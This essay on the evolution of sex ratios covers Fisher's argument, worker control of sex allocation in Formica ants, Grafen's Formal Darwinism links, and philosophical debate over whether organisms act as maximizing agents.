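It is still useful to ask what a mother would do if she wanted as many grandoffspring as possible, mainly because the question leads a biologist to calculate the right quantity. The biologist compares the expected success of a son with that of a daughter, and this comparison shows which way selection pushes the sex ratio. The calculation also gives the correct ratio in cases where a plausible but mistaken goal would not. For example, when sons take more food to raise than daughters, mothers who aimed for equal numbers of each would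 produce too many sons.

Frank's *Foundations of Social Evolution* (1998) develops this economic approach in detail. It treats natural selection as a problem of measuring value, with three exchange rates: Fisher's reproductive value; marginal value, which converts a little more investment into the benefit it brings; and relatedness, which converts a relative's offspring into an equivalent number of one's own. An ordinary sister shares half of a female's genes by descent, so selection favours neither a female who raises one offspring herself nor one who gives the same resources to a sister who can raise two. Animals don't have to do this arithmetic, but biologists need all three exchange rates to predict their behaviour correctly.

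Goal language also suggests which conditions mothers might respond to. Many parasitoid wasps mate on the patch where they hatch, before the females fly off. If only one mother has laid eggs there, her sons compete with each other to mate with her daughters, and extra sons add no grandoffspring. A mother who wanted as many grandoffspring as possible would have just enough sons to fertilize her daughters. With more mothers on the patch, extra sons would be worth having because they could also mate with other females' daughters. In Hamilton's simplest model, the best share of sons is (n − 1)/(2n) for n mothers, which is 25% for two and 45% for ten.

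Females do adjust their broods in this direction. According to *Information constraints and the precision of adaptation*, researchers have shown in many species, especially parasitoid wasps, that females lay a less female-biased brood as more of them lay on the same patch. This is much closer to a goal than a fixed tendency is, because the mother changes her behaviour with her circumstances in the way that would bring her more grandoffspring. But she responds to the number of mothers laying nearby, so the wasps don't support the idea that mothers monitor the sex ratio of the whole population.

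Alan Grafen has tried to justify this way of speaking mathematically. He also helped produce one of its best predictions, about ants.

### Why ant workers should prefer one sex

In ants, bees and wasps, a fertilized egg develops into a female and an unfertilized egg into a male. A male therefore has a mother but no father. He has only one set of chromosomes, and every sperm he makes carries the whole set.

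This gives workers, the females who raise the queen's young, a stronger genetic interest in some of those young than in others. If the queen mated only once, two sisters receive identical genes from their father, and these make up half of each sister's genes. They also share, on average, half of the genes they get from their mother, which adds another quarter. Their relatedness is therefore 0.5 + 0.25, or 0.75. A brother has no genes from the father, so a worker is related to him only through their mother, by 0.25. She is three times as closely related to her sisters as to her brothers.

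If the queen mated with two males who fathered equal numbers of daughters, half of a worker's sisters have a different father. She is related by 0.75 to her full sisters and by 0.25 to her half-sisters, an average of 0.5. Her relatedness to her brothers is still 0.25, because males have no father. The ratio of her relatedness to sisters to her relatedness to brothers, which biologists call the relatedness asymmetry, therefore falls from 3:1 to 2:1. For n equally successful mates it is 1 + 2/n. For the queen it is always 1:1, since she is equally related to her sons and her daughters.

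In 1990 Boomsma and Grafen asked what workers should do if colonies differ in this ratio and workers can tell which kind of colony they live in. They predicted that workers would specialize, raising females in colonies where the ratio is above the population's average and males where it is below. Biologists call the result a split sex ratio. Specializing this way would maximize the workers' inclusive fitness, which counts the genes an individual passes on through relatives as well as through its own offspring.

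An example shows why the workers shouldn't simply raise sisters and brothers in proportion to relatedness. Suppose that the queen mated once in 70% of colonies and twice in the other 30%, that all colonies are equally productive, and that males and females take the same resources to raise. If colonies with a once-mated queen raise only females and the others raise only males, 70% of the young are female. Each male then has on average 70/30, or 2.33, times as much reproductive success as each female. The value of a brother to a worker is therefore 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58, compared with 0.75 for a sister if the queen mated once and 0.5 if she mated twice. Workers therefore do best by raising only sisters in the first kind of colony and only brothers in the second, so no single colony has the population's ratio of 70% females.

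The best sex ratio for a colony also depends on how common the other kind of colony is. If the two kinds were equally common and each raised only one sex, there would be as many males as females, and a sister would then be worth more than a brother to workers in every colony. Workers whose queen had mated twice would therefore gain by raising some females too. The population would settle at two-thirds female, with those colonies raising one-third females on average. The workers' best behaviour would thus differ between the two examples even though their relatedness would be the same.

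Boomsma and Grafen expected no split in species whose colonies all have the same relatedness asymmetry, or in slave-making ants, whose brood is raised by workers of another species with no genetic stake in it. They reviewed the existing data and found partial support, which they did not regard as decisive.

### Testing the prediction in *Formica* ants

Liselotte Sundström ran the first direct test, in a Finnish population of the ant *Formica truncorum*. Each colony has one queen, who has mated with one or several males, so colonies in the same place and season differ naturally in relatedness asymmetry. In *Sex-ratio bias, relatedness asymmetry and queen mating frequency in ants* (1994), she reported that the colonies' sex ratios formed two clusters. Colonies whose queen had mated with several males produced a significantly greater proportion of males. All the colonies belonged to one population,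 with one overall sex ratio, so a response to that ratio can't explain the difference between them.

The comparison did not show whether the queens or the workers caused the difference. Queens who mate several times might lay more male eggs, with the workers raising whatever they receive. In *Conditional manipulation of sex ratios by ant workers*, Sundström, Chapuisat and Keller (1996) examined this in a related species, *Formica exsecta*, by following the brood after the queen had laid the eggs. Workers eliminated males, and so raised more new queens, when their queen had mated once but not when she had mated several times. This is strong evidence that the workers' behaviour depends on the kind of colony they live in, although no experimenter controlled how many times each queen mated.

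The split was pronounced in both species. Keller, Sundström and Chapuisat report that colonies whose queens had several mates produced mostly or only males. They could collect enough young queens from only three such colonies in *F. exsecta* and four in *F. truncorum*. Researchers identify a queen's mates from genetic markers in her offspring, so they could miss a mate if two males had identical markers. Keller and colleagues put the probability of this at 2% in *F. exsecta* and less than 1% in *F. truncorum*, which is too low to matter much.

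Other species show the effect less consistently. Meunier, West and Chapuisat (2008), in *Split sex ratios in the social Hymenoptera*, combined the results for seven species of ants and bees in which relatedness asymmetry varied because queens had different numbers of mates or because a daughter had replaced the old queen. This asymmetry explained 20.9% of the variation in sex allocation between colonies. In the four species where the number of mates varied, the average correlation was 0.37, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 0.65. Bourke (2015) concludes that studies have largely confirmed the theory's predictions, which seems fair for the direction of the effect, although most of the variation between colonies has other causes.

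Part of the reason may be that workers have trouble telling how many mates their queen had. She mated before any of them were born and has stored the sperm ever since. Meunier and colleagues suggest that workers have to judge this from the colony's genetic diversity, perhaps by smell. The effect was somewhat larger when a daughter had replaced the queen, which workers should notice more easily. With only seven species, though, the difference could be chance.

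If workers do rely on smell, their behaviour in an ordinary colony fits two descriptions. They may behave as if maximizing inclusive fitness, or they may kill males whenever their nestmates smell alike. An experimenter could test which description is right by adding workers from elsewhere to a colony whose queen had mated once. The colony would smell more diverse, but the original workers would be as closely related to their sisters as before. If the original workers then spared the males, they would be following the smell at the expense of their inclusive fitness.

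The timing of the killing in *F. exsecta* also counts against the idea that workers kill brothers in order to raise sisters in their place. If they did, they should kill the males early, before they have given them much food. Chapuisat, Sundström and Keller (1997), in *Sex-ratio regulation*, calculated the stage up to which replacing a male would benefit the workers, and recorded when workers in the field killed males. Many males survived until shortly before they would have pupated. By then some were too large to be worth replacing, and it was too late in the season to start new females. The workers were reducing the size of the brood, probably because food was short, and they may have fed the males to their growing sisters. This could still serve the workers' inclusive fitness, but an observer who inferred from the final sex ratios that their goal was to replace brothers with sisters would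 have been wrong about what the workers do and when they do it.

Workers in other species reach a similar result by different means. Hammond, Bruford and Bourke (2002) found in *Ant workers selfishly bias sex ratios by manipulating female development* that *Leptothorax acervorum* workers raise mainly queens in colonies with one queen, where relatedness asymmetry is high, and males in colonies with several. They do this by influencing whether female larvae become queens or workers. When a single animal reaches the same result by whatever means are available, that is good evidence that it has a goal. Here different species use the different means, which is evidence about what selection favours. It doesn't show that any one ant could switch methods if its usual one failed.

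### A ratio that no colony aims at

A split sex ratio doesn't by itself show that workers are responding to relatedness. In *Sex Allocation Conflict in Ants*, Rosset and Chapuisat (2006) studied a population of *Formica selysi* beside the Rhône in Switzerland, where most colonies also specialize in one sex. They used genetic markers to measure relatedness asymmetry in 26 colonies and found no connection with the colony's sex ratio. In the colonies they compared, the asymmetry averaged 2.61:1 in male specialists and 2.59:1 in female specialists.

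The queens were responsible for most of the split. In colonies that specialized in males, 99% of the eggs the queens laid were unfertilized, which left the workers almost no females to raise. In colonies that specialized in females, 91% were fertilized. A colony's sex ratio also stayed much the same from one year to the next. This could mean that each queen has a fixed tendency or that she responds to a lasting condition. Rosset and Chapuisat left open whether queens adjust the sex ratio of their eggs to circumstances.

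The workers also had some influence. The proportion of females was higher among the pupae than among the eggs, which suggests that workers had destroyed some of the males. Across the whole population, the ants invested 1.36 times as much in females as in males. This falls between the female-to-male ratios that theory predicts, which are 1:1 if the queens have full control and about 1.87:1 if the workers do. Most individual colonies, however, put more than 90% of their investment into a single sex.

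## Why does Grafen say that organisms act as if maximizing?

Boomsma and Grafen predicted the behaviour of ant workers by asking which brood a worker would raise if she wanted to maximize her inclusive fitness. Field biologists routinely reason this way, although most mathematical geneticists have believed since the 1960s that nothing in their equations justifies it. Grafen has tried to supply the justification in a series of papers he calls the Formal Darwinism project, which began with *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* (1999).

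Darwin's central argument, as Grafen describes it, was that mechanical processes can produce the appearance of design. Population genetics now describes these processes with equations for how gene frequencies change. Biologists describe the appearance of design with the kind of mathematics used in economics, in which an individual has a set of options and picks the one that gives it the most of some quantity. Grafen calls this the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and calls the quantity the maximand.

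Grafen thinks biologists need the analogy because words such as "selfish", "altruism" and "conflict" only make sense for something with interests. He expects attempts to ban such words to fail, and thinks it is safer to tie each one to an exactly defined quantity and then prove that selection produces individuals who behave as if they were maximizing it. A biologist could then say that a mother "prefers" sons without claiming anything about her mind.

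### A rising average and an individual's maximand

In the simplest models of selection, the average fitness of a population rises until it can rise no further. Fisher and the American geneticist Sewall Wright therefore compared average fitness to quantities in physics, such as entropy, that always change in one direction and so show where a system is heading. They also inferred that at equilibrium each individual has the highest fitness available to it, at least among options close to its present one. Only this inference about individuals is a version of the maximizing-agent analogy.

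Grafen points out that when fitness depends on how common each type is, there may be no quantity that always rises as gene frequencies change, even if each individual is still doing the best it can. He also says that Fisher used the maximizing analogy in his sex ratio argument, with reproductive value as the quantity maximized, and specifically described it as maximization by individuals, not by groups or species.

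Among the 100 mothers whose young are 40% male, average grandoffspring fall from 24 to 20 as selection raises the share of sons to one half. Meanwhile, the product of the population's male and female shares rises from 0.24 to 0.25, its maximum. This is a simple case of Robert MacArthur's product theorem of 1965, which Grafen classes as a principle about populations. A single mother in a large population has almost no effect on this product, so she can't be acting as if to maximize it. She does affect her own share of future ancestry, and while the young are 40% male she would maximize it by having only sons.

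Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, calls the search for rising average fitness a "false trail", even in models where the average does rise. Maximizing a population's average fitness would require choosing the gene frequencies of the whole population, but an animal's options are things like its height or the shape of its eye. Proofs that average fitness can fall therefore count neither for nor against the claim that individuals act as if maximizing.

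### The links between selection and optimization

Grafen (2002), in *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program*, connects the two kinds of mathematics. For gene frequencies, he uses an equation that George Price published in 1970. If there is no mutation or unfair inheritance, the change in a gene's average frequency equals the covariance, across individuals, between how much of the gene an individual carries and the individual's relative fitness. A covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. Suppose that 10% of an asexual population carries a gene, and that carriers leave 1.09 times the average number of offspring while the rest leave 0.99 times. The average of the product is 0.1 × 1.09, or 0.109, and the product of the averages is 0.1 × 1, or 0.1. The covariance is 0.009, so the gene's frequency rises from 10% to 10.9%.

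Grafen represents design with an optimization programme, which is a set of options and a rule that gives each option a value. An individual solves the programme if no option in the set has a higher value than the individual's own option.

Grafen needs two more terms. There is no scope for selection if the expected frequency of every possible gene stays the same. There is no potential for positive selection if no option in the set would spread when some individuals adopted it. He then proves four links:

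1. If every individual solves the programme, there is no scope for selection and no potential for positive selection.
2. If all individuals do equally well but could do better, there is no scope for selection, but there is potential for positive selection.
3. If some individuals do better than others, there is scope for selection, and the expected change in each gene's frequency equals its covariance with the values that individuals attain.
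4. If there is neither scope for selection nor potential for positive selection, every individual solves the programme.

Let aᵢ be individual i's option, X the set of options, and g(a) the value of option a, which is its expected relative number of successful gametes. Let pᵢ be the frequency of a gene within individual i, and Δp the expected change in that gene's average frequency.

- Link 1: if g(aᵢ) ≥ g(x) for every i and every x in X, then Δp = 0 for every possible gene, and no x in X would spread.
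- Link 2: if g(aᵢ) is the same for every i, but g(x) > g(aᵢ) for some x in X, then Δp = 0 for every possible gene, but some x in X would spread.
- Link 3: if g(aᵢ) differs between individuals, then Δp = Cov(pᵢ, g(aᵢ)), and Δp is not zero for every possible gene.
- Link 4: if Δp = 0 for every possible gene and no x in X would spread, then g(aᵢ) ≥ g(x) for every i and every x in X.

Link 4 is the one that would entitle a biologist to say that organisms act as if maximizing, because it goes from facts about genes to a statement about behaviour. Grafen admits that all four links may look obvious, but replies that they do so only to someone who already assumes that selection optimizes, which is the assumption he wants to justify.

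The proofs assume that no individual has systematically better luck than another, and that individuals don't affect one another's reproduction. The second assumption excludes frequency dependence, and therefore the sex ratio. An option can include responses to circumstances, within limits that the set X has to specify. For instance, a stag may be able to feed at different times in response to a rainy summer, but not change the size of its skeleton.

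### Grafen's sex ratio model

Grafen (2006), in *A theory of Fisher's reproductive value*, extends the argument to populations with different classes of individual, such as males and females, and applies it to Fisher's case. The model goes as follows:

1. As in Fisher's argument, all males together have a reproductive value of one half, and so do all females.
2. If there are M males and F females, each male is worth 1/(2M) and each female 1/(2F).
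3. A mother has K units of resources. A son takes c₁ units to raise and a daughter takes c₂. She chooses m sons and f daughters so as to maximize m/(2M) + f/(2F), subject to c₁m + c₂f ≤ K.
4. A unit of resources spent on sons gains her 1/(2Mc₁), and a unit spent on daughters gains her 1/(2Fc₂). If sons brought the higher return, every maximizing mother would have only sons, which can't be an equilibrium because the next generation would have no females. The same reasoning rules out a higher return on daughters.
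5. The returns must therefore be equal at equilibrium, which means that c₁M = c₂F. Parents as a whole spend equally on sons and daughters.

For the mothers with 12 units of food, the model gives the same equilibrium as before, an average of three sons and six daughters. With M and F counted per mother, a son is worth 1/6 and a daughter 1/12 at this equilibrium. Since a son takes two units and a daughter one, a mother gains 1/12 from each unit of food, whether she uses it for sons or daughters.

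Grafen says he is drawing conclusions "not about the maximising response, but about the population values". His only reason for asking what a maximizing mother would do is to find the numbers of males and females at which her problem has no single answer. The equation in step 5 contains M and F but not m or f, so it doesn't predict any mother's brood.

The model requires an infinite population, generations that don't overlap, and offspring that stay in the same class for life. It doesn't cover frequency-dependent selection in general, but Grafen says it does include selection on the sex ratio. It can do so because other mothers matter only through M and F. In an infinite population, one mother's brood changes neither, so she can treat both as fixed.

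Grafen tests a rare mutant against a population whose behaviour stays the same from one generation to the next, so he shows that no mutant can do better when spending is equal, but not that a population with unequal spending will move toward equality. He notes that the biologist Peter Taylor defined this second kind of stability separately, in a way that doesn't fit the generality of Grafen's framework. Explaining the movement toward equality still requires Fisher's account of how a tendency to produce the scarcer sex spreads.

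### Wet and dry generations

Grafen's 1999 paper gives an example that has the same mathematics but no sexes. In an infinite asexual species, each generation is equally likely to be wet or dry. A parent divides her effort between offspring that survive only in wet generations and offspring that survive only in dry ones.

Grafen measures success relative to the rest of the population, because the same number of offspring can be a large or a small share of the next generation. One offspring in a population of ten is a tenth of the total, while a thousand in a population of a million is a thousandth. Let s be the share of effort that one parent puts into wet-generation offspring, and x the share that the population puts into them. Her relative success is s/x in a wet generation and (1 − s)/(1 − x) in a dry one. Since each is equally likely, her expected relative success is

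s/(2x) + (1 − s)/(2(1 − x))

This is the Shaw–Mohler formula for the sex ratio, except that the 2s come from the odds of wet and dry weather instead of the equal contributions of fathers and mothers. When x is one half, every value of s gives a score of 1.

Grafen then compares parents who take different amounts of risk. Each parent tosses her own coin and puts either ½ − t or ½ + t of her effort into wet-generation offspring. If t is 0, every parent divides her effort equally. If t is 0.3, half the parents put in 20% and the other half 80%. If a parent's total effort is 1, her average number of surviving offspring is one half for every t, but the variance is t², or 0.09 when t is 0.3. Selection favours no value of t over any other, although bet-hedging theory, in which selection favours parents who avoid risk, would predict that t = 0 wins. Every value of t would spread in a population whose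 average share of effort in wet-generation offspring was not one half, just as mothers with even broods do when the sex ratio is uneven.

All-son and all-daughter mothers are like parents with the largest possible t, but the two cases differ in a way that matters for what Grafen's maximand can show. Suppose a rare lineage always puts 80% of its effort into wet-generation offspring, while the rest of the population divides its effort equally. The lineage's relative success is 1.6 in a wet generation and 0.4 in a dry one. The average is 1, so by Grafen's measure each member does as well as any individual can. Yet after one wet generation and one dry one, the lineage has only 1.6 × 0.4, or 0.64, of its original share, and it will almost certainly dwindle over time. All-son mothers avoid this problem because both sexes reproduce in every generation. An even sex ratio can therefore come from a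 mix of fixed types, but in the wet-and-dry case only mixed strategies, in which each parent tosses her own coin, are neutral.

Grafen accepts that the long-run success of a genotype depends on its geometric mean, the average one gets by multiplying across generations. He answers that individuals make decisions, whereas the carriers of a genotype, taken together, don't. That explains his choice of maximand, but an individual can then be maximizing it while her type is dying out. The relation between the two averages is still in dispute. In *Context Matters*, Takacs and Bourrat (2024) respond to Autzen and Okasha, who had criticized their account of it.

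### What the claim rules out

When the population's sex ratio is even, every mother solves Grafen's optimization programme whatever mix of sons and daughters she has, so she acts as if maximizing her reproductive value. This is true under all four descriptions that fit an even population, from mothers who aim at even broods to mothers whose chromosomes determine the sex of their offspring. A biologist can't use the claim to decide between these descriptions, because no brood would make it false.

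Mothers of one type can even become maximizers without changing what they do. This happens in the population where every mother has 40% sons until an all-son type appears and spreads to one mother in six. At the start, a mother with four sons and six daughters isn't maximizing, because she would do better with ten sons. Link 2 describes this state, in which all the mothers do equally well and all could do better. When the all-son type has finished spreading, a mother with four sons and six daughters is maximizing, because every mix of sons and daughters is now equally good.

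The claim rules out more behavior when the options differ in value at equilibrium. In an extension of the sex ratio model, Grafen lets mothers choose the size of their offspring as well as their sex. The resources an offspring takes are proportional to its size. A daughter's reproductive success is also proportional to her size, but a son's is proportional to the square of his. If 2 is the largest possible size, four units of resources can produce two sons of size 2, with a total success of 8, or four sons of size 1, with a total of 4. So at equilibrium, a maximizing mother who has sons makes them all as large as possible. The size of her daughters and the number of her sons don't affect her total success. We could therefore tell that mothers in this model weren't maximizing if they had small sons, but not from their ratio of sons to daughters.

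The claim would also have more content if the sex ratio often moved away from one half and mothers could detect this. A mother who had sons whenever males were scarce would then do better than one who had any fixed mix of sons and daughters, so a population without that behaviour would not be at equilibrium if a mutation could produce it. In Grafen's model the ratio stays constant, so a mother would gain nothing from being able to respond to changes in it.

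### Four kinds of maximization

In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch distinguishes four claims biologists might be making when they say selection maximizes fitness.

| | Average fitness of the population | Each individual's own fitness |
|---|---|---|
| At equilibrium | MAX-A: a population is at a stable equilibrium exactly when its average fitness is at a maximum | MAX-C: a population is at a stable equilibrium exactly when every individual has the phenotype that maximizes its own fitness |
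| During change | MAX-B: selection reliably moves a population toward higher average fitness | MAX-D: selection reliably moves a population toward a state in which every individual maximizes its own fitness |

The sex ratio is a counterexample to MAX-A and MAX-B if fitness means the number of grandoffspring, because that number falls as the population moves toward equilibrium. Birch reads Grafen as aiming at MAX-C or MAX-D, and explains that MAX-C is attractive because it allows for best responses, even where all individuals would do better under some other arrangement. Mothers at an even sex ratio are in this position.

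MAX-C depends heavily on what counts as stable. A population in which every mother has 40% sons will stay that way until a suitable mutation appears, even though none of the mothers is maximizing. To deal with such cases, Birch describes a 1996 proposal by Peter Hammerstein, who compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes temporary stops, which depend on genetic details, before it reaches a final stop where no new mutation could do better. Only the final stop would count as stable. As Birch says, theory can't show that real populations reach it, because that depends on whether their environments stay the same for long enough and whether their genetics are flexible enough.

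MAX-D fits the sex ratio if mothers differ in ways their offspring inherit, but the phrase "toward a state in which every individual maximizes" is misleading here. It suggests that mothers improve, when in fact the other broods lose their advantage.

Birch concludes that Grafen's results don't establish a biologically significant maximization principle. He recommends looking for principles that hold under stated conditions, then showing that those conditions held while a particular trait evolved. Fisher's argument is a good model for this because its conditions are well understood. But it yields a principle about the population's total investment in sons and daughters, which doesn't determine how an individual mother divides hers.

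### Okasha and Paternotte's objections

The philosophers Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, sympathize with Grafen's aims but doubt that his links support field biologists' assumption that selection produces well-designed organisms. That outcome requires mutation to supply good designs and inheritance to allow the best one to become universal. Grafen's links hold whether or not these conditions are met.

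Sickle-cell anaemia is the standard example. One copy of the sickle-cell gene gives some protection against malaria, but two copies cause a serious disease. The fittest people have one copy, but they can't pass this combination on reliably, so people with no copies and people with two keep being born. Gene frequencies reach equilibrium with many individuals still far from the best phenotype. Grafen's links all remain true here because each is a conditional. Link 4, for example, applies only when no option would spread, so it doesn't apply here, because a gene that gave everyone the protected phenotype would spread.

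Grafen had discussed this case in 2002, along with a stranger one in which genotypes AA and BB both produce the best phenotype but AB does not. A population of AA and BB individuals consists entirely of maximizers, and its gene frequencies don't change. But when the two types mate, their offspring are AB and so are not maximizers. Grafen concluded that his results do not imply that selection always leaves every individual with an optimal phenotype.

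Grafen later called such cases exceptional and suggested that biologists need only the cases where the links hold substantively rather than trivially. A link holds trivially when its "if" clause is false. Okasha and Paternotte reply that triviality can't separate the exceptional cases from the ordinary ones. In any population, either all individuals are optimal, all are equally suboptimal, or they differ, so exactly one of links 1, 2 and 3 has a true "if" clause and the other two hold trivially.

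Okasha and Paternotte also question the phrase "no scope for selection". People with and without the sickle-cell gene differ in fitness at equilibrium, so link 3 implies that there is scope for selection, even though the gene's frequency isn't changing. Grafen can say this only because he counts every conceivable gene, including genes that nobody carries. Okasha and Paternotte find this reading slightly peculiar, though they don't call it wrong.

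Finally, Okasha and Paternotte think the maximizing-agent analogy is unlikely to extend to games, where the best option depends on what others do, because evolving populations don't always reach an ESS, even when one exists. Another commentator, Sarkar, argues in *Formal Darwinism* that it is implausible that anything closely related to fitness is maximized under frequency-dependent selection.

The sex ratio is one of the easier cases for Grafen, because in the simple models the population approaches an even ratio, and each mother's brood is then a best response. Okasha himself later relied on stable equilibria of this kind to defend a theory of what traits are for, in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection* (2022). But the objection still applies to Grafen's 2006 model, which covers only rare mutants and so can't show by itself that a population will reach its equilibrium.

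Okasha and Paternotte suggest using the links more modestly, as axioms that any definition of fitness should satisfy. Link 3 alone nearly determines the definition, because any two quantities that satisfy it can differ only by a constant.

Grafen (2014) welcomed this reading in *The formal darwinism project in outline*, his response to the commentaries. He admitted overselling the project somewhat, particularly on whether it covers all design in organisms, but emphatically rejected every claim of substantive technical error. He left open whether an optimization programme is the right way to represent design, a question two commentaries had raised. The sex ratio gives some reason to doubt that it is. Calling an eye well designed implies that most other arrangements of its parts would work less well, but when the population's sex ratio is even, a mother would do no worse with any other mix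 of sons and daughters.

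## When does Okasha allow talk of an organism's goal?

Okasha doubts that mathematics alone can show that organisms act as if maximizing, but he doesn't want biologists to stop talking about goals. His 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* examines when they are entitled to do so, a practice he calls agential thinking. In the standard case, according to the University of Bristol's summary of the book, a biologist treats an organism as an agent trying to survive or reproduce, for example, and treats its traits as strategies for doing so. A cactus, for instance, is treated as an agent that grows spines to protect itself from animals that would eat it.

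Okasha distinguishes two types of agential thinking. Type 1 treats the products of natural selection, usually organisms, as agents, as when a biologist says that a mother produces the rarer sex in order to have more grandoffspring. Type 2 treats selection itself as an agent. Examples are the claim that Mother Nature chose the best design and Sober's statement that selection is "aiming" at an even sex ratio (the quotation marks are his). Okasha thinks that biologists often have good reason to treat organisms as agents, but that they should stop treating selection as one.

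### Organisms and Mother Nature

Veit (2021) explains in *Agential thinking* that personifying selection as Mother Nature encourages the common mistake of thinking that selection is directed toward ever fitter and finally perfect organisms. According to Birch's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha considers this a mistake because selection doesn't reliably maximize any quantity except under restrictive assumptions.

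The sex ratio illustrates this, although the example is not Okasha's. If Mother Nature wanted the next generation to be as large as possible, she would choose a population with few males, yet selection moves the population toward an even ratio. Even when selection does increase some quantity, as in MacArthur's product theorem, that quantity need not be any organism's goal.

The two types of agential thinking can diverge more seriously, because selection can operate without producing organisms that pursue their own fitness well. Okasha discusses an example that Birch traces to the economist Arthur Robson. An organism can choose lottery A, which gives it one or nine offspring with equal probability, or lottery B, which gives it one or eight. An organism that wanted offspring would choose A. But suppose all organisms choosing A share a single coin toss each generation, as they would if the outcome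 depended on the weather, while each organism choosing B gets its own toss. In a large population, the B type multiplies by 4.5 each generation. Over one good and one bad generation, it grows about twentyfold, while the A type grows only ninefold. Selection therefore favours B in the long run, and the population ends up full of organisms making what looks like the worse choice. Birch describes this as a conflict of interest between an organism and its genes.

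Okasha concludes that theory doesn't justify the general claim that selection maximizes fitness. A biologist needs evidence about a particular organism before calling it well adapted.

### Unity of purpose

Okasha also requires an organism to have what he calls unity of purpose before it can be treated as an agent. An organism has this if its traits all evolved because they contribute to one goal, the organism's fitness. If some of its parts work against the others, we can't attribute a single goal to the whole organism.

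In another review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Wilson describes Okasha's example of some flowering plants that are made male-sterile by genes in their mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Mitochondria usually pass to the next generation only through seeds, so stopping pollen production doesn't reduce the transmission of these genes. It does reduce the transmission of most of the plant's other genes, which pass through both pollen and seeds. Okasha says that male sterility can't be a goal of the plant, although we can treat it as a goal of the mitochondrial genes. Gini's condition for the sex ratio argument, that both sons and daughters pass on whatever affects the ratio, excludes genes of this kind. Where such genes control the sex ratio, Fisher's argument fails and the parent no longer has a single interest in what the ratio is.

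Groups seldom meet the condition, because their members usually have competing interests. Okasha makes exceptions for groups that suppress internal competition, such as the cells of an animal's body and perhaps the most advanced insect societies. Birch describes a Brazilian ant, *Forelius pusillus*, in which some workers seal the nest from the outside every evening and die in the cold. This makes the colony look very much like one agent protecting itself. But an ant colony may not be unified over its sex ratio, because the queen and her workers can have different genetic interests in it. When *Formica exsecta* workers kill males that hatched from the queen's eggs, it makes little sense to say that the colony has a goal for its sex ratio.

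Wilson objects that almost no organism would meet Okasha's condition if it were meant strictly, because genes that spread at the expense of the rest of the organism are too common. Okasha evidently allows some disunity. But then unity of purpose is a matter of degree, and it is unclear when a biologist should switch from talking about the organism's goals to talking about its genes' goals. A biologist could always keep talking about the organism's goals by saying, for example, that a plant tolerates its mitochondria. Wilson seems right about this, but the problem is smaller if we ask about one trait at a time, since a colony can be united in defending its nest but divided over how many males to raise.

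Birch thinks the condition leaves out an important feature, flexibility. All the parts of a watch serve a single purpose, yet nobody treats a watch as an agent. For Birch, agential thinking suits organisms because they are both well adapted and flexible, so that they face something like a choice. Okasha does mention that organisms also resemble agents because their behaviour is often flexible and often goal-directed, meaning that it reaches the same result from different starting points and despite disturbances. But he regards these features as additional reasons for agential thinking, and adaptation as the basic one.

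By Okasha's standard, a mother with a fixed inherited tendency to have equal numbers of sons and daughters could count as an agent, if that tendency is an adaptation. By Birch's standard, she would have to be able to vary the sex ratio of her brood. Parasitoid wasps would qualify, because they have more sons when more females are laying on the same patch. A mammal whose chromosomes determine the sex of her young would be more like the watch in this respect. Birch's standard is more useful for attributing goals, because an experimenter can test for flexibility by changing a mother's circumstances.

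### Gardner and Veit on whether agents are useful

In *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, Gardner (2019) thinks that Okasha pays too much attention to whether organisms really resemble agents. He argues that the important question for a working biologist is whether the idea of an agent helps her make predictions. Gardner points out that all models contain falsehoods. For example, biologists who study rabbit numbers use equations that allow for a fraction of a rabbit.

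His main argument is that a biologist who says a trait has an optimum must have in mind an agent whose goal the optimum would best achieve. She doesn't have to believe that any real animal has reached it, just as biologists calculate evolutionarily stable strategies while accepting that no real population is ever exactly at equilibrium. Gardner adds that people are much better at solving logical problems when they can think of them in terms of agents with goals.

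Research on the sex ratio gives Okasha some support. The best ratio for a herd with room to grow is very different from the best brood for one mother, so a biologist has to decide whose optimum she is calculating. Gardner thinks she can use evolutionary theory to decide. He reads Fisher's "fundamental theorem" of natural selection as identifying the individual organism as the agent and its fitness as the goal, and he thinks this is more important than whether the theorem predicts perfect adaptation.

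Veit accepts that agential thinking has led to good hypotheses but argues that biologists underestimate its drawbacks. He defines agential thinking as modelling something as making a choice to achieve a goal. People do this almost involuntarily. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed adults a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box, and the viewers attributed intentions to the shapes. Veit reasons that if we see goals so readily, the satisfaction we get from an explanation in terms of goals is weak evidence for it. Many biologists talk this way, but that doesn't show that it helps them.

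His main example is the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. Some mutants produce a glue that holds cells together in a mat on the surface of a broth, where there is more oxygen. Other mutants then arise that benefit from the oxygen without producing glue. Biologists call them cheats, and they multiply until the mat falls apart. In 2010 Rainey and Kerr suggested that these cells might help mats to reproduce, because they can leave a failing mat and found new ones. In an experiment published in 2014, groups became fitter under a life cycle that included the cheats than under one that eliminated them. Veit thinks the word "cheat" made this possibility harder to see. The biologist Corina Tarnita has proposed replacing "cooperators" and "cheats" with "producers" and "non-producers".

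This shows that a word with moral overtones can mislead, but it is weaker evidence against talk of goals in general, and Veit doesn't show that anyone dismissed the hypothesis because of the word. The ants are a better example of Veit's worry. A biologist who assumed that *Formica exsecta* workers kill males in order to raise sisters in their place would have been wrong about when they do it. But Boomsma and Grafen predicted split sex ratios by asking what would serve a worker's interests. This is the kind of success Gardner has in mind, and he is right that imagining an agent can be a good way to reach a prediction. A correct prediction doesn't show that the individual has the goal, however, because mothers with no goal can also produce an even population.

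### Adaptation as a best response

Whether a population ever reaches equilibrium matters a great deal in Okasha's 2022 article, though not much for Gardner's purposes. The article defends the selected effect theory, according to which a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it in the past. The heart's function, for example, is to pump blood, even though it also makes a noise. The theory makes statements about purpose depend on evolutionary history, with no need for a designer, and it seems to explain why traits exist. On one account, zebras have stripes because stripes deterred biting flies.

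Christie, Brusse and colleagues argue in *Are biological traits explained by their ‘selected effect’ functions?* that such an explanation works only in simple cases. Suppose the flies can evolve too, and come to specialize on whichever coat pattern is most common. Stripes then deter flies while rare but attract them once common. The theory still assigns stripes the function of deterring flies, but this leaves out the main reason stripes succeeded, their rarity.

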